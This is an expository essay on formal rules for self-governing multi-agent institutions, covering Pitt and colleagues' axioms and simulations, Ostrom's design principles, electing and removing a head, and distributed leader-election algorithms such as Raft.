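Software designers have a further reason to keep some rules fixed. *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems* (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024) discusses the legal philosopher Peter Suber's thesis that a system of rules with unlimited power to amend itself will end in paradox. The paper illustrates this with a short program in which checking one rule deletes a fact that another rule needs, so the program answers the same question with "true" or "false" depending on which rule it tries first.

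Pitt and colleagues connect the levels by using the result of one decision as an input to the next:

`members' votes × fixed voting method → voting method for this issue`
`members' votes × voting method for this issue → allocation method`
`members' demands × allocation method → amounts allocated`

The members first choose how to count votes on the issue, then vote on how to share the resource, and the head applies the result to their demands. The voting method used in the first step and the identity of the head stay fixed throughout. Pitt and colleagues acknowledge that both could vary in practice, but write no constitutional-choice rules for changing them.

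### Four roles and their powers

An agent can hold several of the institution's four roles at once:

| Role | Powers | Who fills the role |
|---|---|---|
| Member | demand a share, vote, appeal against a sanction | the gatekeeper admits applicants |
| Gatekeeper | admit and expel members | the head appoints a member |
| Monitor | report the level of the resource and what members take | the head appoints a member |
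| Head | appoint the other two officers, allocate the resource, run ballots, impose sanctions, decide appeals | fixed in advance |

Pitt and colleagues are inconsistent about who expels members. The monitor has this power in their description of the roles and in the algorithm for their simulations, but the gatekeeper has it in their axioms and in a diagram of the simulation program. In an example about repeat offenders, the head has permission to expel.

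How powers are divided among the roles affects how much harm one officer can do. Under the axioms, a permitted expulsion takes three steps: the monitor reports the member, the head imposes a sanction, and the gatekeeper expels the member. If the monitor could also expel members, it could act on its own reports. However, the head can easily undo this separation by appointing the same agent as both monitor and gatekeeper.

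### Admitting and expelling members

Any agent that is not a member can apply to join. The gatekeeper's act of assigning the role makes the applicant a member, provided that the gatekeeper has the power to do so. Under the "attribute" method, the applicant must meet published conditions:

`pow(Gatekeeper, assign(Gatekeeper, Applicant, member, Inst)) = true holdsAt Time`
`← applied(Applicant, Inst) = true holdsAt Time ∧ access_method(Inst) = attribute holdsAt Time`
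`∧ role_of(Gatekeeper, gatekeeper, Inst) = true holdsAt Time`
`∧ role_conditions(member, Applicant, Inst) = true holdsAt Time`

The conditions might set a maximum number of past violations, or a minimum time since the last one. Under the "discretionary" method, the last line disappears and the gatekeeper can admit any applicant:

`pow(Gatekeeper, assign(Gatekeeper, Applicant, member, Inst)) = true holdsAt Time`
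`← applied(Applicant, Inst) = true holdsAt Time ∧ access_method(Inst) = discretionary holdsAt Time`
`∧ role_of(Gatekeeper, gatekeeper, Inst) = true holdsAt Time`

An attempt to admit an applicant with too many violations has no effect under the first method but makes the applicant a member under the second. Pitt and colleagues describe admission under the attribute method as automatic, but the axiom gives the gatekeeper the power to admit an agent, not a duty to do so. A gatekeeper that ignored a qualified applicant would break none of the published rules, just as NetBill's authority broke none when it left agent 5 waiting.

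Expulsion also has two methods. The discretionary one gives the gatekeeper this power over every member:

`pow(Gatekeeper, exclude(Gatekeeper, Member, member, Inst)) = true holdsAt Time`
`← role_of(Gatekeeper, gatekeeper, Inst) = true holdsAt Time`
`∧ exclusion_method(Inst) = discretionary holdsAt Time`

Under the "jury" method, the gatekeeper has the power only if the members have voted for the expulsion. Permission follows a separate rule, which is the same for both methods:

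`per(Gatekeeper, exclude(Gatekeeper, Member, member, Inst)) = true holdsAt Time`
`← role_of(Gatekeeper, gatekeeper, Inst) = true holdsAt Time`
`∧ sanction_level(Member, Inst) = Level holdsAt Time ∧ exclusion_level(Inst) = Level holdsAt Time`

The gatekeeper therefore has permission to expel a member only when the member's sanction level matches the level the institution has set for expulsion. Suppose that level is 2 and the method is discretionary. If the gatekeeper expels a member that has never broken a rule, the expulsion takes effect even though the gatekeeper had no permission. Makinson's priest was in the same position when he married a couple against the church's orders. Under the jury method, the gatekeeper can also have permission without power, if a member has reached level 2 but the others have not voted to expel it.

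An agent that the gatekeeper wrongly expels has no valid way to challenge the decision, because only members can appeal, and only against a sanction. It can apply to join again, but the same gatekeeper would handle the application. The published axioms also provide no penalty for the gatekeeper, since the only offence they define is taking too much of the resource.

The permission rule requires the two levels to be equal, so a gatekeeper that waits until the member reaches level 3 no longer has permission to expel it. A designer would presumably want "at least" rather than "equal to".

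### From a demand to a sanction

The axioms for allocation start with the power to make a demand:

`pow(Member, demand(Member, Amount, Inst)) = true holdsAt Time`
`← role_of(Member, member, Inst) = true holdsAt Time ∧ demanded(Member, Inst) = 0 holdsAt Time`
`∧ sanction_level(Member, Inst) = 0 holdsAt Time`

To make a valid demand, an agent must be a member, must not have already made a demand in the current round, and must not be under a sanction. If the institution is using rations, the head then has the power to allocate the ration or the amount demanded, whichever is smaller. It has no power to allocate more to a member it prefers. Pitt and colleagues also want the head to be obliged to make the allocation, because a member with a valid demand is entitled to its share.

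Suppose that agent a is a member, b is the monitor and c is the head. The ration is 30 units, and a has no offences. Pitt and colleagues give the first four events below, without the amounts, and their axioms determine what follows:

1. At time 14, a demands 50 units. It meets all three conditions, so the demand is valid.
2. At time 15, c allocates 30 units to a, the most that the ration allows.
3. At time 16, a takes 50 units. This is a physical act that needs no institutional power, and the resource falls by 50.
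4. At time 17, b reports that a took 50 units. As monitor, b has the power to report any member, and 50 is more than the ration, so a's count of offences rises from 0 to 1.
5. At time 18, c imposes a sanction at level 1. The head has the power to impose a sanction only at the level that matches the member's count of offences.
6. From time 19, a has no power to demand resources. If it sends another demand, the institution ignores it.

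Agent a is still a member, so it can vote, even on how to share the resource. It can also appeal. If the head accepts the appeal, both the sanction level and the count of offences fall by one, which returns a to its starting state. The head can also end the sanction by resetting the sanction level to 0, but the offence stays on a's record. If a takes too much again, the head can impose a sanction at level 2, and the gatekeeper may then have permission to expel a.

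The offence depends on the monitor's report, not on how much agent a took. If nobody had reported a, it would have kept the extra 20 units and its power to demand more. If a had taken only 30 units and b had reported 50, a would have had an offence on its record and could have been sanctioned. Pitt and colleagues assume the monitor is completely reliable, and note that a fuller appeals procedure would have to deal with incorrect reports.

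The head also decides appeals against its own sanctions. In Valencia, a court of syndics hears disputes weekly, and the syndic of the canal concerned takes no part in the decision. The specification has only one head, so it would need another officer or a panel of members to provide the same safeguard.

### What happened in the simulations

Pitt and colleagues tested the principles in simulations with 120 agents, of which 100 began as members and 20 as outsiders. The pool held at most 10,000 units and started full. Every 50 steps, its refill rate changed between low, moderate and high. A run ended early if the pool ran out or the institution had no members left. The researchers ran each combination of settings 100 times.

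A low refill rate added at most 3,500 units per step. When resources were plentiful, each member asked for an average of 50 units in 90% of steps, so total demand was about 4,500 units per step. An institution that ignored the falling supply would therefore use up its reserve. Pitt and colleagues chose the refill rates to avoid both constant abundance and long periods of scarcity.

In the first experiment, all members took only what the rules allowed, while half of the outsiders took resources illegally. In a later experiment, half of the members were non-compliant, which meant that they could take up to 20% more than their allocation. In addition, 5% of members took more or less than they intended by mistake. Pitt and colleagues measured how long the institutions lasted and the total amount that agents took over their lifetimes, which could not exceed about 2.0 million units:

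| Members | Rules in use | How long the institutions lasted | Total taken (thousands of units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compliant | boundaries only | all ran out at about 140 steps | 597 |
| All compliant | boundaries and allocation | about a fifth lasted more than twice as long | 780 |
| All compliant | boundaries, allocation and voting | all lasted to the end | 1,993 |
| Half non-compliant, with mistakes | boundaries, allocation and voting | four-fifths ran out before 140 steps, the rest soon after 300 | 765 |
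| Half non-compliant, with mistakes | the same, plus monitoring | very few ran out | 1,000 |
| Half non-compliant, with mistakes | the same, plus graduated sanctions | none ran out | 1,537 |
| Half non-compliant, with mistakes | the same, plus appeals | very few ran out | 1,581 |

The comparison does not isolate the effect of participation, although the results with and without voting differed greatly. Members voted at every step, and chose rations unless the pool was fairly full. Without voting, an external program followed the same process but reconsidered the method only once every 50 steps. Pitt and colleagues attribute the difference to the program's slow response. A head that checked the pool at every step and applied the same test without a vote might have done just as well. The simulation also left out the time and power that votes would use in a real network.

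Monitoring saved most of the resource when half of the members were non-compliant. But without graduated sanctions, the institution expelled members the first time the monitor reported them, and far more than 50 lost their places, although only 50 were set to take too much on purpose. With graduated sanctions, a member lost the power to demand resources for five steps after its first offence, ten after the second and 15 after the third, and faced expulsion only if it continued to offend. Many more members stayed, and some of the non-compliant ones changed their behaviour.

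Ostrom's historical evidence also supports mild penalties. Records from 1443 and 1486 survive for Castellón, a Spanish irrigation community organised much like Valencia's. She estimates that farmers there had about 25,000 opportunities a year to steal water, but the books record only about 200 thefts. Fines were usually a few pennies at most, although the rules allowed much larger ones. The farmers were much more law-abiding than the simulated population, perhaps partly because they watched one another and met again every season.

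Appeals let even more members stay, but a few institutions now ran out of the resource early. The head accepted an appeal if nobody had reported the member in the previous 30 steps, so some members that had taken too much on purpose escaped punishment. This made them less likely to change their behaviour.

Two further experiments varied how often the monitor checked members, this time with no accidental violations. Each check used 50 units from the pool, so checking 10% of 100 members used 500 units per step, more than a tenth of what all the members usually demanded. When every member was compliant, these checks exhausted every institution's pool before step 150, although no institution had failed without a monitor. Checking 1% of members exhausted very few pools. The ration probably made the problem worse, because it divided the current pool among the members that asked and set nothing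 aside for the monitor.

When half of the members were non-compliant, however, every institution without monitoring failed before step 160. Checking 1% of members caught too few of the non-compliant ones, and every institution still failed, almost 95% of them before step 175. Checking 10% reduced the failure rate to 30%.

### Whether the principles are necessary and sufficient

The results don't support Pitt and colleagues' conclusion that Ostrom's principles are "necessary and sufficient conditions" for lasting electronic institutions. When members complied with the rules, boundaries, allocation and voting were enough, and frequent monitoring made institutions fail. Elsewhere, Pitt and colleagues claim more carefully that monitoring, sanctions and appeals become necessary as compliance declines. This still slightly overstates the need for appeals, since no institution without them failed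 in the experiment with mistakes.

The order of the tests is another problem. Pitt and colleagues mostly added the principles one at a time, in Ostrom's order. To show that voting was necessary, they would also have had to test an institution with monitoring and graduated sanctions but no voting, which they didn't do.

Even with the full set of six, a few institutions exhausted their resource. The set's success also depended on the refill rates. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports that letting language-model agents make their own rules raised a community's chance of surviving intact by 22.5 percentage points when resources were abundant, but gave no such advantage when there was too little to keep everyone alive.

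Ostrom was more cautious. She called her list "quite speculative" and was not yet willing to argue that the principles were necessary, though she expected further research to identify a set that was. In *Explaining success and failure in the commons* (2016), Baggio, Barnett and colleagues looked for such a set in 69 real fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. They used a 2010 list by Cox and colleagues, which divides Ostrom's eight principles into eleven, and counted a case as successful if the resource had not deteriorated and its users had no serious problems with conflict or trust. Successful cases had an average of 8.7 of the eleven principles, and the others had 4.3.

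No single principle was enough for success in Baggio and colleagues' study, and the combinations that worked differed between activities. Clear membership rules, for example, mattered more for fisheries, where the resource moves. Rules that suited local conditions, and a fair balance between what users contributed and what they took, were important for every activity. Only 27 cases had complete records, so the exact combinations are uncertain. Still, the findings fit the simulations quite well, since the value of monitoring in the simulations depended on how members behaved.

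An institution can also be judged on more than whether it lasts. Pitt and Diaconescu point out in a later summary, *The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources*, that software agents with no concept of fairness can't be relied on to vote for fair rules. *Governance by Design* (2026) argues that even all eight principles would leave gaps in a large society of agents, such as how to certify an agent's capabilities. Ostrom studied communities whose members largely shared the same values, which designers of open systems can't assume.

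The simulations ran C++ functions rewritten from the logical axioms, not the axioms themselves. The 2012 paper reports this and lists it as a limitation, although Pitt and Diaconescu describe the specification as a logic program that served as its own implementation. Mistakes in the axioms could therefore go unnoticed. For example, the rule for recording demands puts each new one at the front of the list, and the "queue" method lets the head serve only the demand at the front, so an institution that ran these rules as printed would serve the latest demand first.

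### Officers that nobody appointed

The simulations' main limitation for the study of institutional power is that no agent was ever appointed to an office during a run. Every run started with a head, a gatekeeper and a monitor in place, and Pitt and colleagues assumed that all three offices stayed filled. Agents could leave the institution only by being expelled, and Pitt and colleagues did not test what would happen if the head stopped working. The specification included an axiom that lets the head appoint a monitor, but this axiom played no part in the results.

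Pitt and colleagues varied how much the members took, but the officers always did their jobs, with the head allocating resources correctly and the monitor reporting honestly. The simulations therefore show how an institution can cope with dishonest members when its officers carry out their duties. They do not test a head that favours its friends or refuses to declare the result of a vote.

Because the simulations had no appointments, they also couldn't reveal that an expelled member keeps any office it holds. The head can appoint only a member as monitor, in keeping with Ostrom's principle that monitors should be users or answer to them. But the axiom for expulsion removes only the role of member, and the monitor doesn't need that role to report. An expelled monitor could therefore keep reporting the members that had expelled it. Likewise, an expelled head would remain head and could still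 allocate resources, though it could no longer demand any for itself.

The simulations also assumed that agents would be willing to serve as officers. The resources used for monitoring came from the pool, and officers neither lost nor gained anything by doing the work. In Castellón, by contrast, the syndic received two-thirds of each fine and the accuser the rest. Such rewards give people a reason to take office, though they might also encourage false accusations.

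The simulated members also had no regular meetings like those where Valencia's farmers elect their syndic, because the specification leaves the choice of head to a separate decision arena.

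## Choosing a leader by ballot

Pitt and colleagues wrote no rules for that arena, but their 2012 specification has rules for voting on other matters, such as how to share the resource. Pitt, Kamara and colleagues (2006), in *Voting in Multi-Agent Systems*, had already formalised a fuller protocol based on *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual of parliamentary procedure. Their protocol covers private ballots, one vote per member and the chair's casting vote. A designer can adapt these rules to elect a head.

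A group can also have leaders without electing any, because some members may have more influence than others. An official leader requires more from the group, which has to set up and maintain the office. *Being a leader or being the leader* (2019) uses two simulations to investigate why groups do this anyway. In the first, members of a group influence one another's opinions until they agree. Groups with a single leader reached agreement faster and more predictably than groups with an informal hierarchy, which usually has several leaders, and the time they needed grew more slowly with group size. In the second, slower agreement reduced the gains from organising work that produced resources, and individuals could choose between an informal hierarchy and an official one. Over the generations, groups came to prefer the official one despite the extra resources it required. The advantage came from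 having only one leader, which is a reason to create the office but not a reason to fill it by ballot.

### The rules of the election

The following protocol is a construction from the published rules, with additions where they leave a gap.

| Question | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who can vote? | any member that has not yet voted, while the ballot is open | 2012 rules |
| Who can become head? | a member that one member has nominated and another has seconded | membership from the 2012 simulations, nomination from the usual procedure for motions |
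| Who opens and closes the ballot? | the current head | 2012 rules |
| Who wins? | the candidate with the most votes | one of several methods in the 2012 rules |
| What happens in a tie? | a coin toss | addition |
| Who declares the result? | the current head | 2012 rules |
| When does the new head take over? | immediately after a valid declaration | 2012 rules, with an addition that removes the old head |

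For Pitt and colleagues, the right to vote includes both a power and an entitlement. The entitlement is that the system counts the vote as the member cast it and that the head has a duty to declare the correct result. The power follows this rule:

`pow(Voter, vote(Voter, Choice, Issue, Inst)) = true holdsAt Time`
`← status(Issue, Inst) = open holdsAt Time ∧ role_of(Voter, member, Inst) = true holdsAt Time`
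`∧ voted(Issue, Inst) = List holdsAt Time ∧ Voter ∉ List`

The last line checks that the voter is not on the list of agents that have already voted. The rule checks membership when an agent votes, not when the ballot opens, so a gatekeeper could admit its preferred candidate's supporters during an election. If the gatekeeper expelled a member that had already voted, that vote would still count. A designer can prevent members admitted during the election from voting in it by fixing the list of eligible voters when the ballot opens.

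The 2012 rules let members under a sanction vote. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) describes agents that share a resource under a chair and can vote to change some of their own rules, but it denies the vote to any agent with a recorded sanction. That restriction would be risky in an election for head, because a head with a cooperative monitor could sanction its opponents' supporters just before the ballot.

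The 2012 rules keep the votes in one list and the voters' names in another. The list of names is sorted, so its order doesn't reveal who cast which vote. This protects privacy only if the voting messages are private. Anyone who can read both lists after each vote can also match the new name to the new vote.

The voting protocol that *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* uses as a test case instead stores one current vote for each agent, which the agent can replace until the ballot closes. Another rule clears the votes before the next round. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out this rule when it generated the specification from a plain description, so old votes could affect later results. None of the published 2012 axioms clears the lists either, so an institution that ran only those axioms would let each member vote on a given issue only once, even across ballots. In the construction,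 opening a ballot therefore empties both lists.

### Counting the votes and breaking ties

The 2012 rules allow several ways to determine the winner, and the choice of method can change who wins. Suppose nine members are choosing between Ana, Ben and Cleo. Four rank them Ana, Cleo, Ben; three rank them Ben, Cleo, Ana; and two rank them Cleo, Ben, Ana.

- Under plurality, Ana wins with four first choices.
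- In a runoff, Cleo drops out and Ben beats Ana by five votes to four.
- Under the Borda count, with two points for a first choice and one for a second, Cleo wins with 11 points, and Ana and Ben get eight each.

Under the 2012 scheme, the members can first vote on the counting method, using a method that the designer has fixed. If these nine members know one another's preferences, each will rank the three methods by the candidate each would elect. If the designer has fixed plurality for this first vote, it would select itself and then elect Ana. The runoff would likewise select itself and elect Ben, and the Borda count would select itself and elect Cleo. The extra vote makes no difference in this case, because the designer's choice of the first method determines who becomes head.

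*Robert's Rules* instead encourages an assembly to keep voting until one candidate has a majority, according to Electowiki's *Robert's Rules of Order*. People may change their votes because they are persuaded or tired, but software agents with fixed preferences might not. If the nine members above never changed their votes, they would vote forever, because no candidate has five first choices. A designer who wants a majority winner needs a rule that eliminates candidates or limits the number of rounds.

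A chair's casting vote is a common way to break ties, but it is unsuitable when the chair is a candidate. The rules in Gloucestershire County Council's *Voting* give the chair a casting vote on ordinary matters but require a coin toss if the election of a chair is deadlocked. In software, a random number can replace the coin toss, but an agent that generated it alone could cheat. Instead, each member can commit to a secret number. Once all have committed, they reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the winner. The protocol needs a penalty for an agent that refuses to reveal its number because it can see that its candidate would lose.

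### Handing over the office

In 2012, Pitt and colleagues gave declarations a general effect. If the head has the power to declare W the result of a vote on an issue, the declaration sets that issue to W. When the issue is who should be head, the rule becomes:

`declare(Head, Winner, head_of, Inst) initiates head_of(Inst) = Winner at Time`
`← pow(Head, declare(Head, Winner, head_of, Inst)) = true holdsAt Time`

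The 2012 specification records separately for each agent whether it is head, so making Ben head would not stop Ana from being head as well. The construction instead uses the fluent `head_of(Inst)`, which can have only one value at a time, so the declaration that installs the new head also removes the old one. An agent has the role of head exactly when it is the value of this fluent.

Suppose an institution has four members, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev. Ana is head, and she and Ben are the candidates. The ballot follows the sequence of opening, voting, closing and declaring that Pitt and colleagues use in a short example about choosing rations.

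| Time | Event | Facts that hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana opens the ballot | the ballot is open, both lists are empty and all four members can vote |
| 2 | Cleo votes for Ben | votes: Ben; voters: Cleo; Cleo has no power to vote again |
| 3 | Cleo votes for Ben again | no change |
| 4 | Ana votes for Ana | votes: Ana, Ben; voters: Ana, Cleo |
| 5 | Dev votes for Ben | votes: Ben, Ana, Ben; voters: Ana, Cleo, Dev |
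| 6 | Ana closes the ballot | nobody can vote; Ana has the power to declare a result and a duty to declare Ben the winner |
| 7 | Ben votes for Ben | no change, because the ballot is closed |
| 8 | Ana declares Ben the winner | Ben is head, and Ana is an ordinary member; no further declaration is possible |
| 9 | Ana appoints Dev as monitor | no change, because Ana is no longer head |
| 10 | Ben appoints Dev as monitor | Dev is monitor |

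Ana keeps the powers of the office through time 8 itself, and Ben can use them from time 9.

The office's unfinished business passes to Ben. If Cleo made a valid demand for resources before the election, Ben now has the duty to meet it. The gatekeeper keeps its position because nothing in the election ends it.

Control over the closing time gives the head an advantage. If Ana had closed the ballot at time 4, the instant it voted, the result would have been a tie, and a casting vote would have let Ana stay in office. The protocol used to test language models forbids the chair to close a ballot before a set time. However, a closing takes effect whenever the chair makes it while voting is under way, so a chair that closes early breaks the rule but still ends the ballot.

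### A false declaration

Suppose that at time 8 Ana declares itself the winner. The 2012 rules make this a breach of duty:

`obl(Head, declare(Head, Winner, head_of, Inst)) = true holdsAt Time`
`← role_of(Head, head, Inst) = true holdsAt Time ∧ status(head_of, Inst) = closed holdsAt Time`
`∧ votes(head_of, Inst) = Votes holdsAt Time ∧ method(head_of, Inst) = Method holdsAt Time`
`∧ winner(Method, Votes, Winner)`

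The count appears in this rule but not in the rule for what a declaration does, which requires only that the head have the power to make it. Pitt and colleagues print no axiom for that power. The construction so far gives the head the power to declare any candidate the winner once the ballot is closed:

`pow(Head, declare(Head, Candidate, head_of, Inst)) = true holdsAt Time`
`← role_of(Head, head, Inst) = true holdsAt Time ∧ status(head_of, Inst) = closed holdsAt Time`
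`∧ candidate(Candidate, Inst) = true holdsAt Time`

Ana's false declaration is therefore valid, and Ana is officially the elected head. Likewise, in the protocol used to test language models, a chair's declaration ends the procedure whatever the declared outcome. The declaration also resets the votes, so anyone wanting to prove it false would have to look up the original voting messages.

One remedy is to make the power depend on the count, by adding the last two lines of the rule for the duty to the rule for the power. Ana could then declare only Ben the winner. Expulsion already works this way under the jury method in the 2012 rules. Artikis's specification also allows for it, because the power to declare a motion carried is separate from the power to declare it lost, although Artikis doesn't print the conditions for either.

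This remedy is not enough when the sitting head is a candidate. Ana's false declaration has no effect, but Ana still remains head because nobody has validly declared Ben the winner. The designer also needs a rule for installing Ben. The result could take effect automatically when the ballot closes, or another agent could gain the power to declare it after a deadline, just as the system lowers the price when an auctioneer fails to.

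A second difficulty is that members may not be able to check the count. If voting messages arrive late or computers keep different records, some members may treat Ben as head while others still follow Ana. The disagreement could also emerge later. Suppose Ben takes office and appoints a monitor, and an audit then finds two missing votes for Ana that would have changed the result. If the program adds them to the record and recalculates, Ben was never head, so the monitor's appointment and every report the monitor made were invalid.

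The alternative is to leave a false declaration valid and punish the agent that made it. Artikis's specification does this for a different abuse. The chair can give the best candidate exclusive use of the resource, but it must not give the same agent a fourth turn in a row. If it does, the assignment is valid, but the program records a sanction against the chair. Artikis used an automated reasoning tool to confirm that a forbidden assignment always leads to a sanction, even when the agent gets its turn.

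Under this approach, everyone knows who is head as soon as they hear the declaration, and the head's decisions stand even if the count was wrong. Common-law courts have a similar rule, the de facto officer doctrine, which generally upholds the acts of an official whose election or appointment later turns out to be defective. The weakness is that a fine may not deter an agent that can gain a whole term of office by lying. In the 2012 institution, the head also imposes the sanctions, so Ana would have to sanction itself.

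Making the power to declare the result depend on the count is better when every member can verify the votes and the true result takes effect without the head's help. When the votes are secret or the records may differ, it is safer to treat the declaration as valid until an independent officer annuls it, and to let decisions made in the meantime stand.

### When the head runs the election or the office is empty

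Even if the votes are counted honestly, Ana is in charge of its own re-election, because the head decides when to open and close the ballot. Artikis uses the same arrangement for votes on rules, where the chair of the resource also chairs the vote. This is less troubling when the vote is about how to share the resource than when it is about the chair's own job.

The opposite problem arises when there is no head. If only the head can open a ballot, nobody can open one, so no member has the power to vote and the office stays empty. In the protocol used to test language models, voting starts when one agent proposes a motion and another seconds it. Members could therefore begin an election without a chair, but they could not finish it, because only a chair can close the ballot.

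Moving the election to a higher decision arena does not solve this, because someone has to run that arena too. Artikis lets agents vote on each level's rules at the level above. However many levels there are, the agents cannot change the rules of the top one. A designer therefore has to provide a starting point that does not depend on an earlier election.

A returning officer, an official who cannot be a candidate, could run the election. In its guide to meetings, Hampden-Sydney College gives part of this job to tellers with no direct personal interest in the question. They count the ballots and their chairman reads out the report, then the chair of the assembly rereads it and declares the official result. A chair who announced a different winner would contradict a report everyone had just heard. In software, the officer could be a program that belongs to the system, like those that manage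 the Barcelona institutions, but the members would have to trust its owner.

If the officer is a member, the head should not appoint it. The 2012 paper suggests an alternative. Its outline of the institution includes a vote for the gatekeeper, although elsewhere the head appoints that officer. The gatekeeper and the head could each run the elections for the other's office. If the elections took place at different times, neither officer would run its own, and the institution would be unable to hold elections only if both offices were empty at once.

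A default rule could give any member the power to open and close a ballot while there is no head, provided that voting stays open for a minimum time. Artikis lets a rule change take effect without a vote if one agent proposes it, another seconds it and nobody objects. With the same rule for nominations, members could fill an empty office without a chair whenever they all agreed on a candidate.

A founding appointment, written into the starting conditions, is simpler than a ballot but doesn't provide a replacement if the first head leaves. It also gives the members no say, unless they accept the head by choosing to join.

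*Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-Governing Voluntary Organisations* (Scott, Mertzani and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which the members create the institution themselves. Agents ride "megabikes", vehicles with several riders, in search of rewards while avoiding a threat that can destroy them. They first negotiate who will share a bike, then agree on its rules, and finally choose a leader, which they can do by vote, by weighted criteria or by taking turns. Since every rider has explicitly agreed to the rules, the first leader's authority comes from that agreement and not from an earlier office. Requiring everyone's agreement is practical here partly because agents choose whom to ride with. It would be harder for farmers who all depend on the same canal. Negotiation also takes time and communication, which is dangerous when a threat is approaching, so Scott and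 colleagues propose that the agents agree in advance on rules that can replace some later discussions.

All these solutions assume that the members know when the office is empty. If Ana's computer crashes, Ana can't act as head but still officially holds the office, because no event has ended Ana's term and changed the value of `head_of`. The institution needs a constitutive rule under which a certain period of silence counts as leaving office.

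### Leader election in distributed computing

Engineers of distributed systems, in which several computers work together over a network, have studied this kind of failure since the 1970s. They often need one computer to coordinate the others, for example by deciding the order in which they all apply changes to a shared database. The algorithms for choosing that computer are also called leader election.

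Hector Garcia-Molina published the bully algorithm in 1982. Every computer has a unique number, and the highest-numbered one that is working becomes the coordinator. Suppose computers 1 to 5 are running and computer 5, the coordinator, crashes:

1. Computer 2 gets no reply from computer 5 and sends an election message to computers 3, 4 and 5.
2. Computers 3 and 4 reply, so computer 2 drops out. Each of them then sends its own election message to the computers with higher numbers.
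3. Computer 4 replies to computer 3, which drops out as well.
4. Computer 4 gets no reply from computer 5 within the time limit and announces that it is the coordinator.

If computer 5 recovers, it starts another election and takes over again, which gave the algorithm its name. The method relies on working computers replying within a known time. If computer 5 is only slow or cut off from the others, both it and computer 4 may act as coordinator.

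Raft, which Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014, uses votes to avoid such conflicts. It divides time into numbered terms. The leader regularly sends the other computers a message, called a heartbeat, to show that it is working. A computer that receives no heartbeat for a random interval, typically a fraction of a second, starts a new term, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. Each computer can vote for only one candidate per term, and it rejects any candidate whose record of changes is less up to date than its own. To win, a candidate needs votes from more than half of the total number of computers, and crashed computers count toward that total.

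Two candidates cannot both have a majority, because at least one computer would have had to vote for both. Raft therefore guarantees at most one leader per term. If no candidate wins, each waits for a new random interval and tries again. A group of five computers can replace its leader as long as three of them are working and can exchange messages quickly enough.

Raft has no starting problem, since every computer follows the same rule and any of them can call an election when it stops hearing from the leader. It also deals with former leaders by putting a term number on every message, so that computers can reject instructions from an earlier term. An institution spread over a network could number its heads' terms too. If Ana had not yet heard about Ben's election and sent out an allocation, the members would see that it came from an earlier term and ignore it.

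These guarantees depend on the computers following the algorithm. A Raft candidate counts its own votes, so a dishonest one could claim a majority it never received. Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov addressed this problem in 1999 with a system called Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance. Its computers take turns as leader, and a new leader has to show signed messages proving that enough of the others agreed to replace the old one. A head could similarly attach signed votes to its declaration so that every member could check the result, but ordinary signatures would also reveal how each member voted.

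Leader election algorithms also have a narrower purpose than an institution's election. Any of the computers can coordinate a database if it is working and has the necessary records. The computers have no interests for a leader to favour or neglect, and Raft has no rules about which computer deserves the position or how a leader should treat the others. Even if the leader ignores every request from one user, the other computers have no reason under Raft to call an election as long as the leader's heartbeats keep arriving.

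## Removing a leader who will not go

The members of an institution that shares out water or electricity may want to replace a head that works without interruption but gives its friends the largest shares. Pitt and colleagues give three grounds for changing the occupant of a role: the agent leaves the system, performs badly or incorrectly, or cannot carry out its duties. They treat the head as fixed, so their axioms include no act that removes it. A designer has to add rules for detecting each problem, starting a removal, deciding on it, and running the institution until a successor takes over.

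### Rules for each ground

The following rules are an invented example that fits the election described earlier, in which Ana was head and Ben, Cleo and Dev were the other members.

| Ground | Who detects it | Who can start the removal | Who decides | Who acts until there is a successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head resigns | everyone, from its message | the head | nobody, because the message ends its term | a deputy |
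| The head performs badly | the members it has treated wrongly | any member with a seconder | the members, by vote | the head, with reduced powers, until the vote ends |
| The head disappears or cannot do the work | a program that checks deadlines | the program | nobody, because a third missed deadline ends the head's term | a deputy |

NetBill lets a merchant resign only when it has no open quotes or undelivered goods. A similar condition would be a mistake for a head, because an agent that has decided to leave can disconnect anyway. It is better to accept every resignation and pass the unfinished duties to the successor.

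For a head that has disappeared or can't do the work, the rule might be:

`miss_deadline(Head, Inst) initiates head_of(Inst) = none at Time`
`← head_of(Inst) = Head holdsAt Time ∧ missed(Inst) = Count holdsAt Time ∧ Count ≥ 2`

`Count` is the number of deadlines the head had missed before this one, so the office falls vacant at the third missed deadline. Deadlines are a better test than Raft's heartbeats because a head's computer may keep sending messages after it has lost its connection to the pumps. The rule also covers a head that could work but won't. Outsiders can't always tell inability from refusal, but they need a new head either way, and the difference matters only if they also want to punish the old one.

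Bad performance is harder to detect because the head may still meet every deadline. *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems* (Pitt, Busquets and Riveret, 2013) describes an institution in which members queue for resources, ranked by claims such as need and past contribution. The head has the power to allocate resources to any member, but permission to serve only the one at the front. A head that serves a friend out of turn therefore makes a valid allocation but breaks a rule.

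In another of their models, a member that collects less than its allocation has the power to report a violation, and the head can respond by ordering more checks. This works if another member took too much. If the head is at fault, the complaint reaches the wrong agent. Pitt, Busquets and Riveret themselves cite the Roman principle that nobody should judge their own case, so a complaint about the head should go to someone else. In the construction, a returning officer runs the vote, and the officer's power to remove the head depends on the count:

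`pow(Officer, remove(Officer, Head, Inst)) = true holdsAt Time`
`← role_of(Officer, returning_officer, Inst) = true holdsAt Time ∧ head_of(Inst) = Head holdsAt Time`
`∧ votes_to_remove(Inst) = For holdsAt Time ∧ members(Inst) = M holdsAt Time ∧ For > M/2`

In an institution with four members, Ana loses office if the other three vote against it. Ana can't prevent this by abstaining or by declaring a false result. But a friendly gatekeeper could keep Ana in office by expelling Ben and Cleo before they voted. Only Ana and Dev would remain, and Dev's single vote would not be a majority of two. The institution should therefore suspend expulsions and admissions during a removal vote, along with the head's powers to appoint officers and impose sanctions.

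### The gap between two heads

Under the 2012 rules, only the head can allocate resources, impose sanctions and decide appeals. If the office is empty, members can still make valid demands, but nobody has the power to meet them. The reservoir remains physically open, so members may start taking resources without permission, and nobody can sanction them. A deputy can allocate resources under the existing method until there is a new head. It should not have the power to choose new officers or change the method, since the members have not elected it to do so.

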